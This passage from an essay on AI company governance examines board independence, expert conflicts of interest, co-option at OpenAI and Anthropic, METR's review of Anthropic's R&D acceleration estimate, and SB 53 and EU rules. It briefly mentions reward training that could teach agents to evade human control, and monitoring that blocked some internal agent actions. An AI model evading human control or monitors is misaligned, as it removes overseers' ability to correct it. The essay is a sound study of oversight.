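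These changes might not raise the scores by much, because the method gives credit only for what appears in the framework. If Anthropic left its new committee out of the framework, its score on that criterion would stay at 25 per cent. Including the committee would also make the commitment easier to enforce than a promise in a press release, because California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they break them. That fine is small relative to Anthropic's revenue, which was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

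## How far does evidence from other ventures apply to AI developers?

A company planning a dam can look for an independent engineer among thousands who have never worked for it. An AI developer has far less choice, because most people who understand its newest models have worked for, advised or sold something to an AI developer.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the non-profits concerned with the gravest AI risks as a small world. It gives the example of Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), who is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. People also move between rivals. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who was also on the SSC, left for Anthropic the same week that Zico Kolter joined the committee in August 2024, according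 to The Bradford Era.

### Two experts and their ties

Kolter, who chairs the SSC, co-founded the AI security start-up Gray Swan and is its chief technical adviser, according to the speaker biography in Datadog's *Zico Kolter*. AI developers are natural customers for a company that tests and protects models. Someone with shares in such a company could lose money by angering a developer, or make money by persuading developers to buy more tests. Selling the shares would remove both incentives, and another co-founder, Dan Hendrycks, chose to divest. Kolter's job at the engineering company Bosch seems a smaller worry, since Bosch doesn't compete with OpenAI.

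Whether Kolter would count as independent under the British governance code depends on how much business Gray Swan has done with OpenAI and how much of Gray Swan he owns. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both figures.

Christiano's main tie to OpenAI is an older one. He led its alignment research until 2021, so he is close to the code's five-year limit for former employees. He has promised to stay out of all model evaluations in his government job, which prevents an OpenAI director from judging OpenAI's rivals for the government. But he had been evaluating models there, so the government has lost much of the use of a scarce expert. Recusal wouldn't work on the SSC, because a member who stepped aside whenever OpenAI came up would have nothing to do.

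### Are such ties the price of competence?

Non-financial ties can also weaken oversight. While METR was investigating Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, the company offered a job to one of the report's co-authors, who declined it. Mother Jones reports that METR disclosed the offer and now requires anyone in that position to step aside. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A director who hopes to work in the field again has similar reasons to stay on good terms with developers.

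Shared beliefs are harder to detect. Almost anyone who has worked at an AI developer has decided that building advanced AI is acceptable. A director with that background may be excellent at judging whether a safeguard works but poor at questioning whether the company should build the model at all. Christiano is a partial exception, since he says publicly that the industry is not on track to make the risk acceptable.

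The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much independence is worth giving up for expertise. In that example, generalists with no ties acted on 24 per cent of the damaging reports that reached them. An expert who understands 80 per cent of the reports does equally well if

0.8 × s = 0.24, so s = 0.3

where s is the chance that she acts on a report she understands. Her ties could cut that chance from 80 to 30 per cent before the generalists became the better choice. The figures are invented, but they show why a developer might reasonably accept an expert with ties. They don't justify a committee made up entirely of such experts. One or two can explain the test results to colleagues who have no ties and hold most of the votes.

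Some of those colleagues could come from other dangerous industries. David Robinson, who recently left a job leading safety transparency at OpenAI, argues that AI companies should rely on safety experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. This would widen the pool of qualified candidates, and few of the added people would depend on AI developers for their careers. A nuclear engineer would know to ask what happens if the emergency shutdown fails, but she would still need someone like Kolter to tell her whether a model could get around it.

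### Co-option at OpenAI and Anthropic

The next table shows co-option, Coles and colleagues' measure, for the two AI developers. Sam Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019, and Dario Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021. The last column is based on the assumption that OpenAI's Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley were independent.

| Board or committee | Members | Joined after the chief executive took office | Co-option | Independent and not co-opted |
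|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI board, early November 2023 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 33% |
| OpenAI board, March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 14% |
| OpenAI's SSC, September 2024 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Anthropic board, after April 2026 | 7 | At least 4 | At least 57% | 0% |

Co-option on OpenAI's board quadrupled within four months of Altman's return, though he didn't necessarily choose the newcomers. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined under the agreement that brought him back, which the outgoing directors had also accepted. But all five newcomers knew what had happened to the directors who opposed him.

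The measure can distinguish between OpenAI's boards because Altman, although a co-founder, became chief executive more than three years after the company began. At Anthropic, a founder has always been chief executive, so the figure in the table would stay at zero even if the company replaced every outside director with a critic of Amodei.

The meaning of the measure changes further when an outside trust selects directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose four of Anthropic's directors, a majority of the board, so it makes more sense to ask who chose the trustees. Of the five current trustees, only Neil "Buddy" Shah was among those Anthropic's board picked in 2023, which means that, by that count, the company directly chose 20 per cent of them.

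That probably understates management's influence, since the trustees consult Anthropic before choosing new members. The best evidence of the trust's independence would be an appointment that managers had opposed, but the consultations are private. Until such evidence appears, we can learn something about OpenAI's board from Coles and colleagues' findings, but very little about Anthropic's.

### When is the design stage?

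HS2 had one main design stage, and most of its expert directors joined after it. AI developers train new models every few months. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A director who joined in August would have been too late to influence the first model's training but might have affected how Anthropic tested the third.

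The design stage for a company's ownership and control is its founding. Anthropic's founders planned the trust then, when investors had less to lose by agreeing to it. A technical expert on the board at that time could have contributed to the company's safety rules but would have had no advanced model to examine.

The design stage for the technology itself comes before each large training run, when developers decide what data to use and what behaviour to reward. If Christiano is right that rewards could teach agents to evade human control, changing the rewards before training would take much less work than trying to correct the finished model.

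The SSC's power is clearest at release, but by then a developer's own staff may have used the model for weeks. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An agent with access to a company's computers can do harm before any customer sees it, so a safety committee should review a model before its first wide use inside the company.

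Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that regulators should oversee the developer as a whole rather than each model, because companies update their models almost weekly. Future models may also learn continuously, which would make it hard to say where one ends and the next begins. Part-time directors can't approve weekly updates, but they could decide in advance which changes need their approval, much as a clinical trial's charter sets out what its monitoring committee will do.

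A late appointment does less harm to an AI developer than it did to HS2, because new models are so frequent. But this advantage shrinks if each model helps to build the next. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that every new model would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to check that it was safe before it was used to build its successor. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI's improvement of AI.) A committee that needs six weeks to review a model would finish about 20 weeks before the next one if models arrived every six months, but would have no time to spare if they arrived every six weeks. At the faster pace, a director who missed two meetings might miss the entire review of a model.

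### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has given outsiders a rare chance to compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public about a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez says that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

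In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

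In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story published by KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

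METR also estimated the speed-up in October. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. One index of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, though Brinsa reports that different assumptions about task difficulty moved that figure from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

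Readers can't properly check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic had the right to redact the report. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He did not address the criticism of the August report. Five days later, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it had met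 the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

Only two people, McCandlish and Amodei, have the final say on whether Anthropic's risk assessments are adequate. Both are founders with a vote in Founder LLC.

### What could the directors have seen for themselves?

Anthropic's directors could still have seen the evidence that the redactions kept from the public. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages to the company. The board's safety and risk committee could ask for the full report and invite METR to discuss it without managers present. Delaware law also lets directors inspect company records for purposes reasonably related to their job, so they have a stronger claim to the evidence than METR, whose requests Anthropic was free to refuse.

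A director did not need to understand machine learning to ask why the public version of the August report sounded more certain than the other version. An estimate of 1.97 also deserves attention when 2 would bring new obligations. Audit committees know this problem from company accounts, where a profit just above the target may mean that managers have adjusted the figures. The estimate doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic did so, but it gives a director good reason to ask how the company reached it.

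An expert could have asked better questions, such as how much the answer depended on which tasks counted as difficult. She might also have remembered that the same part of Anthropic's February report had needed work. METR (2026) reviewed that report too, and said in May that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Directors could also ask for regular figures instead of waiting for a risk report. Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human oversight. Business Today reports that this share rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In August the company analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents. Its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total, and human reviewers received about 50 urgent cases a week. A director who saw these figures every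 month would have noticed how quickly the work was changing.

But managers would still choose what to measure, which was also a weakness of HS2's board papers. Someone outside the company has to check the figures, and the terms of that person's access matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they had no way to discover what the company had left out.

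OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

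These limits mostly concern what the public may read. A developer could keep its secrets and still inform its directors if the assessors first gave their full report to the board's safety committee and managers could redact only the published version.

### What do proposals and rules ask of directors?

Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, proposed in 2023 that developers set up an internal audit team to check whether their risk management works. The team would report directly to the board, usually through the audit committee, and staff could bring it their concerns. Directors would have to protect its independence from senior managers and act on what it found. Schuett acknowledges that managers could still capture the team, and that its members might lack the skill to notice a bad practice. When Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies,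 seven scored zero on internal audit.

Schuett has also examined, with Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, how to design an AI ethics board, which could sit inside or outside the company. They set out the choices a developer has to make about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decisions and resources. The most important choice for oversight is whether the ethics board's decisions bind the company. If they don't, the ethics board can give the directors information and advice, but the directors still decide whether to act on it.

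Developers of the most capable AI models can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company meets the code's standard for oversight if it assigns oversight to a specific committee of its supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Under the code, companies should also give the people responsible for managing risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee still has no staff of its own, the company would have to explain how the committee gets enough support from elsewhere.

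California's SB 53 requires less of directors. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes their internal governance practices, but the law doesn't require a safety committee or an independent chair. The provision that most directly involves directors requires a large developer to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The developer must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, whereas Boeing's ombudsperson reported to a manager. Directors don't receive complaints about themselves.

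If three models can finish training between July and October, a quarter is a long time to wait for a report, so a board would do well to ask that urgent warnings reach it immediately. The threat of a fine may not help much either. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a company breaking its own framework, and many frameworks use wording such as "may consider", which creates commitments that are difficult to break.

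Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires directors to have technical knowledge, so a company could comply with both by assigning oversight to directors whose experience is entirely in finance.

Ball proposes that AI developers who accept stricter oversight gain protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. Private bodies authorised by government would certify the developers that volunteered. Even directors who cared only about profit would have a reason to support good safety practices. But the protection would also reduce what the company stood to lose from misuse, so the scheme would depend on the certifiers being demanding.

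### A chief executive with staff and investors behind him

All these proposals work only if people follow the board's decisions, which OpenAI's staff and investors refused to do in 2023. A sceptic could reasonably say that another committee or a better expert would have made no difference.

This objection is weaker when the board wants information. A safety committee can read METR's full report without investors' support. Staff may also side with the board in a dispute over safety. In September 2026, OpenAI postponed a model because of its own researchers' concerns. Employees can more easily support a board that has recorded a warning and its reasons for acting on it.

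Outside authorities can help too, because even a popular chief executive has to obey the law. State attorneys general already have a role in protecting OpenAI's committee. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's unredacted report and whatever else the company knows about the speed-up.

A board that delays a model for three months protects the public from that model, but not from the models of rivals that carry on. Amodei called in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, did not, according to Tom's Hardware. Christiano thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination, although a single developer can slow its own work and publish evidence about the danger.
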